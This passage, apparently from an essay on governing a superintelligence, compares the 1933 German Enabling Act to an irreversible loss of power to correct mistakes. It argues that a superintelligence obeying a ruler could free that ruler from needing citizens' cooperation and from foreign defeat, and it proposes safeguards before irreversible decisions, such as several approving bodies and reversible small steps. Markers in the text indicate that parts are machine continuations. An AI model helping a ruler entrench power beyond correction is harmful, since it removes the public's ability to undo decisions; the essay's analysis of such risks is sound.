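An electorate or its representatives can also give up the power to correct their mistakes. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was not free, since stormtroopers filled the building and the Communist members were in prison or in hiding. The Nazis had won only a third of the votes in the last fully free election. No German voted in another free national election until 1949, after foreign armies had destroyed the regime. Foreign armies might not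 be able to defeat a government whose orders a superintelligence carried out.

Some of the dictatorships' failures might not carry over either. If Herd is right that an obedient superintelligence would give its ruler honest information, a famine caused by false harvest reports would be much less likely. But the ruler would also depend less on farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, and needing their cooperation has limited what dictators could do.

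Safeguards that work before a decision are more relevant when the decision is irreversible. Several bodies can be required to approve an instruction, critics can publish their objections first, and courts can forbid some options altogether. Controllers could also keep some of the benefit of elections by having the superintelligence act in small steps that a later vote can undo. Voters would have to make the right choice the first time if it could not be divided into such steps, as with launching probes that will spread through the galaxy and cannot be recalled.
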